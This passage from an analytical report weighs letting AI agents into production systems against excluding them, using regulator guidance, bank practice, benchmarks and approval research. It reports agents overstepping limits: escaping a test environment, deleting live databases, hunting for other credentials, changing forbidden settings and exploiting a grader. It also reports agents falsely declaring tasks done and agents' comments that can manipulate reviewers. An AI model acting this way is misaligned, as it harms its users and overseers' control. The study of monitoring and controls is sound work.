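- a rule that agents may not change their own privileges
- separate environments for agents, with no ability to write to the logs

The agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. People who would treat an agent like any other holder of a powerful credential say much the same. The guidance concludes that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, which allows for wider access later.

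CISA's announcement gives a milder version of the advice. It lists limiting broad access among the main recommendations but omits restricting agents to low-risk tasks. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), includes both and adds that organisations should adopt agents "cautiously".

### What US banks did

American bank supervisors were asking about agents before the summer's best-known failures. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had begun asking banks where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, and whether they had "kill switches" to shut systems down.

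In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Several large and mid-sized banks responded by tightening controls on their own agents, according to unnamed sources in a November 2026 Reuters story published by Hindustan Times. The number of sources for each measure varies widely.

| Measure | Sources | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems, and improving detection of harmful activity | Four | Exclusion from some systems, plus monitoring |
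| Reviewing kill switches, and studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials | Four | Detection and shutdown |
| Restricting agents' credentials and activities, and isolating test environments from daily operations | Two | Access control and exclusion |
| Bringing agents into existing identity and access-management programmes | Two | Access control |
| Keeping passwords and records beyond agents' reach, and limiting how long agents can work | One | Access control |

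Some of these controls existed before July, and three sources said that banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them as needed. The story names no bank that took a particular internal measure, and it reports that no bank had suffered an incident of this kind. Peter Chapman, technology chief at Grasshopper Bank, said on the record in American Banker's *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* that his bank was similarly reinforcing the importance of what data, privileges and environments its models could access.

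All the major US banks still use agents in areas including payments and wealth management, according to the same Reuters story. The story doesn't define "critical systems", so a bank might have blocked agents from its main account records while letting them handle payment queries. One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing and fraud detection in case they had to shut an agent down, which suggests that agents already do some of that work.

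Banks were much stricter with other people's agents. Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents from its platforms, according to an Axios story summarised in Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts*. The brokerage Charles Schwab leaned towards letting them read balances and transactions but not move money, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. A bank can set permissions and keep logs for its own agent, but when an outside agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may not know it is an agent.

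### Live credentials in staging

Critics of exclusion point out that a staging environment often gives access to production. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task when it found a token that could delete live data. Some companies have no separate staging environment. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* concedes that many people who build software with AI don't create one, which makes its advice against connecting to production hard for them to follow.

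Even a company that carefully separates staging from production may use some of the same keys in both. Venture Crane, a small company that runs several software ventures, has different staging and production keys for its own systems, but shares keys for some outside services because they don't offer a separate test version. An agent in staging could therefore send a real request to one of those services.

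A company also can't rely on an agent to recognize whether it is working in production. *The Dev Environment Your Agent Treated as Production* (tianpan.co, 2026) argues that models tend to treat "the database" as the live one because most writing about agents and databases concerns live systems. That claim is based on one engineer's observations, and the agent at PocketOS did the opposite.

Supporters of exclusion answer that an agent with a live key was never excluded. They would isolate it properly and give it a settings file with fake values. This answers the objection in principle, but it means exclusion requires the same careful configuration that supporters say companies tend to get wrong. Exclusion still makes mistakes easier to spot, because any production key in an agent's environment is a clear sign of one, while a company that lets agents hold some production keys has to judge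 each key.

### Staff who connect agents anyway

If a company denies agents access, employees may connect them through their own accounts without permission. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *Read-only isn't enough*, a post on the developer site DEV, claims that teams with a read-only agent "quietly hand it write access" when someone needs an urgent fix at 2 a.m. A reader of Khachatryan's article commented that a read-only rule at their workplace lasted about two weeks before someone said to let the agent fix the problem.

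According to Mint's summary of the Axios report, bank customers have similarly given agents their login details, even though the banks' rules require customers to log in themselves. A bank has less control over customers than over employees, but the case shows that people will lend an agent their credentials when it saves them effort. Banks are also interested in detecting agents that use employees' credentials, which suggests that they think this could happen at work too.

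A supporter of exclusion can reply that people break all kinds of access rules, and that an employee who would ignore a ban might also give an agent more permissions than approved. That's fair, but a total ban gives more people a reason to break it because it leaves them no approved way to get the work done.

A better reply is to take away the credentials that staff could lend to agents. If developers' everyday accounts can't change production, neither can agents running under those accounts. Developers would request temporary access when they needed it, through a process that an agent couldn't complete for them. That could work, but it restricts people as well as agents, and it slows the urgent repairs that tempted staff to break the rule.

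### Code that reaches production later

An agent with no access to production can still write code that runs there. Once a pipeline installs the code, it runs with the live application's permissions, so a mistake in it can delete customer records as thoroughly as a direct command would.

Supporters of exclusion have a good reason to allow agent-written code in production while keeping the agents themselves out. Finished code is fixed, so a person can read it, test it in staging and know that the same code will run in production. The agent's work is therefore ordinary automation by the time it reaches a live system. The objection that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance no longer applies in the same way, although the code can still contain bugs.

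This works only if the pipeline is protected. In *How do you sandbox an AI coding agent from production credentials?*, a question-and-answer page from the security company Akto, William (2026) recommends that agents propose changes on separate branches, which are working copies of the code, and that people approve each release to production. He also warns against giving production credentials to jobs that run untrusted code. Pipelines often test a proposed change automatically before anyone has read it, so if the test job holds a production key, the agent's code can use that key.

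Human review is the weak point. Khachatryan admits that approvals can become "rubber-stamp gates" and notes that an agent's comments on its own work can manipulate the people reading them.

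## The case for letting agents in under access controls

Amazon told the Financial Times that the Kiro interruption was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the use of an AI tool a coincidence and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

People who would let agents into production under access controls argue that the danger comes from the permissions, not from whoever uses them. They also argue that a company that keeps agents out loses the useful work they could do.

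### Amazon's causal claim

Amazon is probably right about the permissions. A person or a script with the same role would also have passed AWS's permission check and been able to delete the environment. With a narrow enough role, Kiro's plan would have failed at its first deletion request.

But a broad role does no harm until someone uses it badly. An engineer with that role might have chosen a smaller repair, and nobody would have noticed that the role was too broad. To call the agent's part a coincidence, Amazon would have to show that a person was just as likely to delete and rebuild a live environment. It has published no error rates to support that claim, which is much stronger than saying that a person could have done it.

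Amazon also has a commercial interest in this explanation. It sells Kiro to other companies and told the Financial Times that customer growth was strong. If the cause was a badly configured role, customers can keep using the agent as long as they configure it more carefully, and they are responsible for the next accident. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS says "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take".

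Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which went further than its explanation required. If the role's settings had been the whole problem, correcting them would have been enough. Peer review can also catch a bad decision by someone whose permissions are correct. Requiring it doesn't contradict Amazon's account, because people make bad decisions too, but it shows that Amazon chose not to rely on permissions alone. Kiro's default of asking before every action is also a safeguard beyond permissions.

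### PocketOS as a chain of ordinary failures

A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that carries articles by professional firms, makes a similar argument about PocketOS without having an agent to sell. It attributes the deletion to four failures:

- a token with far more power than its purpose needed
- an API that deleted data without asking for confirmation
- backups stored in the same place as the live data
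- an agent set up to run destructive commands without a person's approval

Security staff knew how to prevent all four long before AI agents existed, and the commentary concludes that only the speed of the damage was new. It also quotes Crane, who blamed the industry for connecting agents to production faster than it was building ways to do so safely.

The commentary calls the deletion request "unauthenticated", although the token authenticated it, and repeats Crane's disputed claim that every Railway token had full powers. Neither point weakens the argument much. A bigger problem is that the commentary compares the agent's actions to what an unsupervised contractor with too many permissions might do, but also says that agents have no judgement at all. A company that gives a contractor broad permissions relies partly on the contractor's judgement, for example to ask before using a key found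 in an unrelated file. If agents have no judgement, they need narrower permissions than a person doing the same job.

Supporters of access controls can accept that. They argue that permissions should limit agents, which doesn't require an agent's permissions to match anyone else's.

### Why permissions might be enough

The case for access controls holds even if agents are unreliable, because a credential can be used to do the same damage whoever holds it. If PocketOS had used a token that could only change web addresses, no agent, tired engineer or thief could have deleted the database with it. If the company had instead banned agents and left the token as it was, an engineer or a thief could still have deleted the database.

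Companies need access controls even if they keep agents out, because somebody still has to be able to change production to release software and repair outages. They already have to decide who may delete what, keep backups out of reach of any credential that can delete the original data, and get a second opinion on dangerous changes. Better controls should protect against agents' mistakes as well as everyone else's. This assumes that agents don't strain the controls in some new way, which supporters of exclusion dispute.

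Access controls also address the objection that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. A company only needs to know what the agent's credential allows, and it can look that up. This is convincing for an agent that is only allowed to restart one service, but less convincing for an agent with several hundred permissions.

Regulators in several countries have accepted least privilege for agents, mostly as advice rather than law. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce the limit through authentication and authorisation. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges. Both bodies presumably expect companies to give agents access to some important systems, since the advice would otherwise have little purpose.

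Google and others also want companies to limit an agent's permissions to its current task and require fresh authorisation for anything beyond it. For example, an agent repairing a web server might have permission to restart that server only until the repair is finished.

### How well agents repair live services

The main reason for a company to want agents in production is repair. When part of a live service fails, the engineer on call has to work out what broke, fix it and confirm that customers can use the service again, sometimes in the middle of the night. Researchers test agents on this work by running an application with artificial customer traffic and breaking something on purpose. Most of them use Kubernetes, software that runs an application's parts across a group of machines and restarts any that stop.

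Early tests could make repair look easier than it is. AIOpsLab and ITBench, both from 2025, let agents change a running system. AIOpsLab counted a repair as successful if every part of the application was up afterwards, and ITBench if the alert had cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that kept restarting things could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

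SREGym is a benchmark of 90 problems that can add distractions, such as an unrelated part that crashes and recovers by itself. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a checklist. It then submits a repair, and a program checks whether the live system is healthy. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, had the best results both with and without distractions. It got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs without distractions and 53.7% with them.

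Agents did much worse on kinds of failure that the older tests had left out. Without distractions, Claude Code scored 60.8% on problems taken from those tests and 28.2% on 13 new ones. With distractions, it scored 48.7% on the same 13, which suggests that 13 problems are too few for a precise score. When the researchers made a disk return occasional errors, Claude Code and Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, both blamed the application, and neither suggested checking the disk in any run.

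*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with stricter marking and limited permissions. Its 20 tasks involved an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service, and 12 of them contained more than one fault. An agent had an hour and could read logs and measurements, but it could make changes only through the access each task provided. To pass, it had to restore the service under continuing traffic. The repair also had to survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, leave protected data intact and stay within the task's scope. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, did best, passing about 64% of the time at its second-highest reasoning setting.

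Agents in Incident-Arena were fast, making their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. An engineer woken by an alert might only just have logged in by then. The agents were much worse at knowing when to stop. Of the 1,638 runs in which the agent made every change in the reference solution, 672 still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, most often because it made a harmful change after the correct one.

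Real outages can also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour and called on the agent every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a rule-based program with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. That figure probably understates what agents can do, because the test used two inexpensive models, removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and gave no credit for later repairs.

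With Kimi K2.5, one of the two models, five of the nine agents left customers with more errors and delays than if nobody had acted, by up to 50%. Eight of the nine left customers better off with the other model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Small differences are probably noise, since one agent, ORBIT, apparently made no changes and its results were still as much as 7% better than doing nothing.

Database work may be harder still. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench (2026), a test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system 17.9%. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer test with 454 expert-annotated problems, also found persistent limitations in database agents.

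### What vendors claim

Vendors report much better results. AWS's DevOps Agent reads monitoring data, logs and records of recent software changes, then identifies an incident's probable causes and recommends a fix, according to AWS News' *AWS DevOps Agent helps you accelerate incident response and improve system reliability* (2025). In a blog post, AWS says that customers who tried the agent before its full release reported recovering up to 75% faster, and that it found the right cause 94% of the time. Microsoft has a competing product, Azure SRE Agent.

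The second figure is hard to reconcile with independent tests of diagnosis. In Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), every leading model scored below 50% at identifying the cause of a Kubernetes failure when the benchmark was released in May. The incidents that AWS's customers face may be easier, or customers may accept a less precise answer than the benchmark requires. Newer models may also do better. The first figure, "up to 75%", describes the best result rather than the typical one.

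AWS also reports that Western Governors University, an online university, resolved one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. The agent traced the problem to a configuration setting and found internal documentation that staff hadn't known about. Another customer says in a testimonial published by AWS that its average recovery time fell from 9.07 hours to 3.25. AWS, the vendor, chose which customers to feature, and the two-hour figure is a guess at how long the university's disruption would have lasted without the agent.

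Even so, if the second customer's figures are right and its agent caused the improvement, a rule barring the agent from all production data would add almost six hours to each outage.

### How much of the gain needs write access

The gains in both AWS cases came from faster diagnosis. The customer with the shorter recovery times credits the agent's access to its logs, and a company could let an agent read logs without letting it change anything. On this evidence, a company loses a lot by shutting agents out entirely, but it may lose much less by only forbidding them to make changes.

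Agents also spend most of their effort reading the state of the system. In SREGym, 60% to 72% of the agents' tool calls were read-only commands, and agents typically ran 19 to 28 of them before first attempting a repair. The number of commands is a poor measure of their value, however, since a single restart may end an outage.

A better measure is how often an agent that has found the cause also chooses the right repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave models the logs and measurements from 302 failures of a demonstration shop. Each model had to name the faulty part and the type of fault, then choose a repair and what to apply it to. The strongest setups nearly always named the right part, but they chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3% of cases. For example, if a part of the shop failed because it couldn't look up another part's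 network address, a model might restart the failing part, which wouldn't fix the address lookup.

Some of this gap comes from the way the test works. Qi and colleagues also gave the correct diagnosis to a fixed rule, such as "for a memory shortage, raise the memory limit", and it chose a valid repair 59.9% of the time. Knowing the faulty part and the type of fault is evidently not always enough to choose a repair. But the best model, which had all the logs, did no better than the rule.

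| Test | What agents faced | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis and IBM | Kubernetes failures, diagnosis only | Below 50% at launch | Not tested |
| SREGym, Clark and colleagues | 90 problems on live systems | 38.1% to 72.6% | 40.4% to 78.5% |
| R2Act, Qi and colleagues | 302 recorded failures of one application | 91.4% to 99.7% for the strongest setups, faulty part only | 36.8% to 60.3%, valid plans |
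| SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | Up to 49.1% | Up to 2.4%, while the fault was active |
| Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues | 20 tasks, twelve of them with several faults, under limited permissions | Not graded | Up to about 64% |

SREGym is the exception in the table, because some agents repaired more failures than they correctly diagnosed. Even after a wrong diagnosis, they fixed the problem in 22% to 62% of cases. Some recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy without understanding the cause. Others tried a change, saw that the failure persisted and tried something else. Both approaches require write access, and both might damage a live database.

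Claude Code's results give a rough idea of what write access added. In runs without distractions, it repaired 75.6% of the failures, and in 60.7% of runs it got both the diagnosis and the repair right. So in about 15% of runs it repaired the failure despite a wrong diagnosis, and a read-only agent would have missed those repairs. But it diagnosed 72.6% of the failures correctly, and a competent engineer given those diagnoses could probably have repaired most of those failures. A read-only agent working with an engineer might therefore do about as well as an agent with write access working alone, though more slowly.

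The delay from having an engineer apply the agent's fix matters more for some companies than for others. A bank with engineers on duty at all hours might lose a few minutes, but a company whose three developers are all asleep might lose the rest of the night.

### An expected-loss example

Whether the gain justifies the risk depends on numbers that companies rarely have. An invented example shows which of them matter.

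Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs a month on a production system, each worth $20 to the company, for a total benefit of $20,000. The agent takes a harmful action in one run in 10,000, so the company can expect about one every ten months. If nothing contains the damage, each harmful action costs $500,000, or an expected $50,000 a month. That is more than the benefit, so the company would do better to keep the agent out.

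Now suppose that permissions and backups limit the damage to $5,000. The expected loss falls to $500 a month, and access is clearly worthwhile. The main point of the argument for access controls is that they reduce the expected loss even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

Controls sometimes fail, though. Let q be the share of harmful actions that the controls fail to contain. Each harmful action then costs $500,000 with probability q and $5,000 otherwise, so the expected monthly loss is:

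0.1 × (q × $500,000 + (1 − q) × $5,000) = $500 + $49,500 × q

This equals the $20,000 benefit when q is about 39%. Controls could fail in more than a third of incidents and the agent would still pay for itself. If the uncontained loss is $5 million, however, the limit drops to about 4%. Two other changes to the example also lower it considerably:

| Change to the example | Access pays until q reaches |
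|---|---|
| None | About 39% |
| An uncontained loss costs $5 million | About 4% |
| A harmful action occurs in one run in 1,000 | About 3% |
| Read-only access already provides $15 of the $20 | About 9% |

The last row matters because few companies face a choice between full access and nothing. If an agent can provide three-quarters of the benefit by reading alone, write access has to justify its risk with the remaining $5,000 a month. Combined with an uncontained loss of $5 million, that brings the limit below 1%. (The example ignores the risk that a read-only agent leaks data.)

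An average also doesn't show how bad a single loss can be. With a loss of $5 million and a q of 2%, access earns the company about $9,500 a month on average, but the company has a roughly one in 40 chance each year of losing $5 million. A large company could accept that risk, but the loss might bankrupt a small one despite the good average.

### What the example leaves unknown

Supporters of exclusion can accept this arithmetic and reply that nobody knows q or the largest possible loss. Public cases can't be used to estimate q, because when a permission check blocks a bad command, there is usually nothing to report. Controls failed in all four cases described earlier, but the public record would look much the same whether controls fail in 1% of incidents or in 50%.

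An audit of permissions may also underestimate q. The agent at PocketOS looked for another credential when its own didn't work. If agents tend to look for ways around obstacles, their harmful actions will tend to occur where the controls are weakest. A company could then set 99% of its permissions correctly and still have a q far above 1%.

Incident-Arena offers some support for this worry. Its designers limited what agents could do, but in 448 of the 3,000 runs the agent still changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. In 261 of those runs, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. The designers may have left these settings open on purpose, to see whether agents would leave them alone. In an earlier version of one task, however, an agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own code on the grading machine, which the designers did not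 intend.

The rate of harmful actions is uncertain too. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Fu et al., 2026) tested coding agents on harmless but vague instructions of the kind that engineers often give. The agents went beyond what the instruction allowed in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, far more than the one in 10,000 used in the example. But neither figure can replace the example's rate, because the test used vague instructions deliberately and overstepping an instruction isn't the same as causing a $500,000 loss.

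A company may misjudge the largest loss an agent could cause because it is wrong about what its own credentials can do. If someone had asked Crane beforehand what he could lose if an agent used his token, he probably would not have included the company's whole database.

Supporters of access controls answer that exclusion can fail too. A company that bans agents from production but leaves a live key where an agent can find it risks an uncontained loss and gets none of the benefit of using agents. Uncertainty about controls therefore counts against both policies, though probably less against exclusion, because its mistakes are easier to spot.

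The other answer is that a company can learn more about its risks in advance than supporters of exclusion suggest. It can log in with the agent's credential and try the deletions that the credential shouldn't allow, preferably on a copy of the system. It can also restore a backup on an ordinary day and see how long that takes and how many orders are missing afterwards. This gives a fair estimate of the damage a deletion would do, but a company can't rehearse a leak of its customer list in the same way.

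## Deciding by type of action: human approval and undo

The middle view limits agents by type of action. An agent may act alone where a mistake would do little harm and someone could easily reverse it. Other actions need human approval first, and a company might forbid a few altogether. Permissions alone don't make these distinctions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says a valid credential may give access to a system but "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized".

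*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. At the middle setting, an agent can read logs and edit the user's own project files without asking, but needs confirmation to submit a job or change anything else. After trying the system out, the designers added a rule that the agent must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because it might otherwise change the file that sets its own permissions.

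Many engineers already judge an agent's permissions by type of action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% would never allow deletion.

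### Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, by how the company could recover from them. By default, its gate sends calls in classes R2 to R4 to a person for approval and leaves the rest to the agent software's existing rules.

An action's class depends on the company's recovery arrangements as well as on the command. Overwriting a file can count as easily reversible if the company saves a copy first, but the classifier doesn't make that copy, so if the copying program stopped working, the gate would still let the agent overwrite files.

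Software can always undo changes to an agent's context, which is the text the model has received so far. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates this from changes to the outside world, which are only partly reversible. If an agent deletes a table, for example, removing the deletion from its context doesn't restore the table.

A reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Nobody reported lost data when Kiro deleted a live environment at Amazon, but the interruption lasted 13 hours. *Can You Undo It?* therefore uses reversibility to supplement limits based on severity, not to replace them.

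### Least autonomy

Least privilege limits the permissions of one identity at a time. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this doesn't account for what agents can do together. An agent with no access to payroll data may be able to approve another agent's request for it, or hand work to an agent that has permissions it lacks.

Parisel arranges a company's systems in a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, departments and finally single resources. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest branch that contains both:

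distance = F × 1 / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that branch, counting the root as zero, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. At equal sensitivity, two actions in different divisions are four times as far apart as two in different departments of the same division. Parisel calls this distance a "blast radius", but it measures how widely authority spreads, not how much damage one action can do.

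One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel counts the influence only if the actions involved are at least a chosen distance apart. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

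- No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a fixed budget.
- The company has explicitly allowed every such influence between agents.
- Influence between agents doesn't undermine an approval or connect areas that the company wants to keep separate.

In Parisel's invented company, one agent can write audit evidence and read records kept for legal cases. The evidence and records belong to different divisions and are highly sensitive, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or 0.875. This exceeds the budget of 0.5, so the agent breaks the first condition even without influencing anyone.

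For the middle view, the theory is of little use in choosing which actions to hold for approval. The distance between reading the orders table and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource, and Parisel states that distance doesn't measure severity. The theory is more useful for choosing who approves. The Five Eyes guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. Under Parisel's third condition, the agent making a request should have no significant influence over the agents that approve it.

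### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test, aimed at prompt injection. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside world

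An agent must work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check, if it needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Meta gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that can access and change live internal systems. To keep untrusted input out, the company filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it.

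An agent that repairs outages is harder to fit into the rule. It changes a live system, and the error logs it reads may include text that visitors typed into the website. Unless the company filters those logs, the agent has all three properties and needs approval for its repairs. Waiting for approval removes some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

Meta warns that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. None of the four production failures described earlier involved a reported prompt injection, so an agent could follow the rule and still delete a database in the same way.

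In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose enforcing the rule as a hard limit. An agent that has read private data counts as having that property until its session ends, even if it gives up access, because the data is still in its context. Each extra permission also uses up part of a budget. Reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9, and the amount used rises as the agent gets closer to having all three properties. The researchers leave open how well this would work in practice.

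### Six actions in production

The table applies the Rule of Two to six actions at an online shop, then sorts them by harm and reversibility. The last column is one reasonable reading of the middle view, and companies could differ on it.

| Action | Rule of Two properties | Can the company undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an error log | B, and A if it contains visitors' text | Nothing to undo unless data leaks | Allow |
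| Restart one web server | B and C | Usually nothing to undo after a short interruption | Allow, with a limit on repeats |
| Release new code to 1% of customers | B and C | Usually, by returning to the old version | Allow if a program watches for errors |
| Change one product's price | B and C | Yes, except for orders already placed | Allow small changes and ask about large ones |
| Email every customer | B and C | No | Ask |
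| Drop (delete) the orders table | B and C | Only from a backup, without the latest orders | Ask or forbid |

The Rule of Two treats the last five actions alike. Parkinson and colleagues' three weights would probably also treat them alike, since all five are writes, but their scheme lets a company ban particular operations outright. Only criteria based on harm and reversibility distinguish a restart from dropping a table.

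Sorting actions by type can miss a harmful series whose last step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse it.

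### How carefully people review requests

Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests as of March 2026, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users aren't reading them.

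Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live database. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product.

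Independent evidence also suggests that attention fades. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. Their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' code may have improved, however, which would justify some of the extra approvals. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

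*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script but not that the script deletes files.

People approve fewer unsafe actions when the approval prompt tells them more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 24.2% when the screen showed the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and a plain chronological log of the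 same facts did nearly as well. The fuller screen raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Even with the better screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also had an advantage over most engineers, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand has much less reason to expect it.

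Letting people set rules for types of action in advance doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Some reviewed every action, some reviewed only the actions a model flagged as doubtful, and some wrote four standing rules based on an action's consequences. The standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary. People had set most of their rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions.

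### Automatic approval classifiers

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of the approval decisions. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because developers can normally review those edits in their version history. The classifier, itself a language model, checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

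The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier towards a bad decision, and the results of its tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reconsiders with step-by-step reasoning. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

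In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

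An independent test on harder tasks produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks of the kind involved in running live systems. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. Among the actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The researchers say the different tasks explain the gap, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's. But engineers often give vague instructions about live systems, so Anthropic's 17% may be too optimistic for that work.

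Over a third of the changes in this test were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited a state file instead. A state file can determine what a later command deletes, as it did at DataTalks.Club, even though an edit to it looks easy to reverse.

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to its 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding them as a second check would have caught few more. People who saw only a few risky requests might do better, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

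Both of Anthropic's articles still recommend human review for high-stakes changes to production. A test in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands gives some reason to doubt this advice, though Anthropic distinguishes careful review from clicking through prompts. A company that follows the advice has to make sure people review these changes carefully.

### A disagreement between two US agencies

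MeriTalk (2026), a news site about government technology, reported that two US officials disagreed about human oversight at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said that the "human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would restrict AI tools' privileges and monitor them continuously while they do the work and report back.

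They may disagree less than it seems, since MeriTalk doesn't report Phogat saying that a person must approve every action. Whether reviewers can keep up depends largely on the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500, and points out that routine requests use up attention needed for the dangerous ones. A decision took 33 seconds on Hossain and colleagues' fuller screen. At that rate, five requests take under three minutes and 500 take more than four and a half hours. An understaffed agency could manage five requests a day but probably not 500.

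Agencies can also watch for reviewers who have stopped paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people approve work they benefit from. The last rule would bar an engineer woken at 2 a.m. from approving the agent's repair, because approving it would let the engineer go back to bed.

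### Building in an undo

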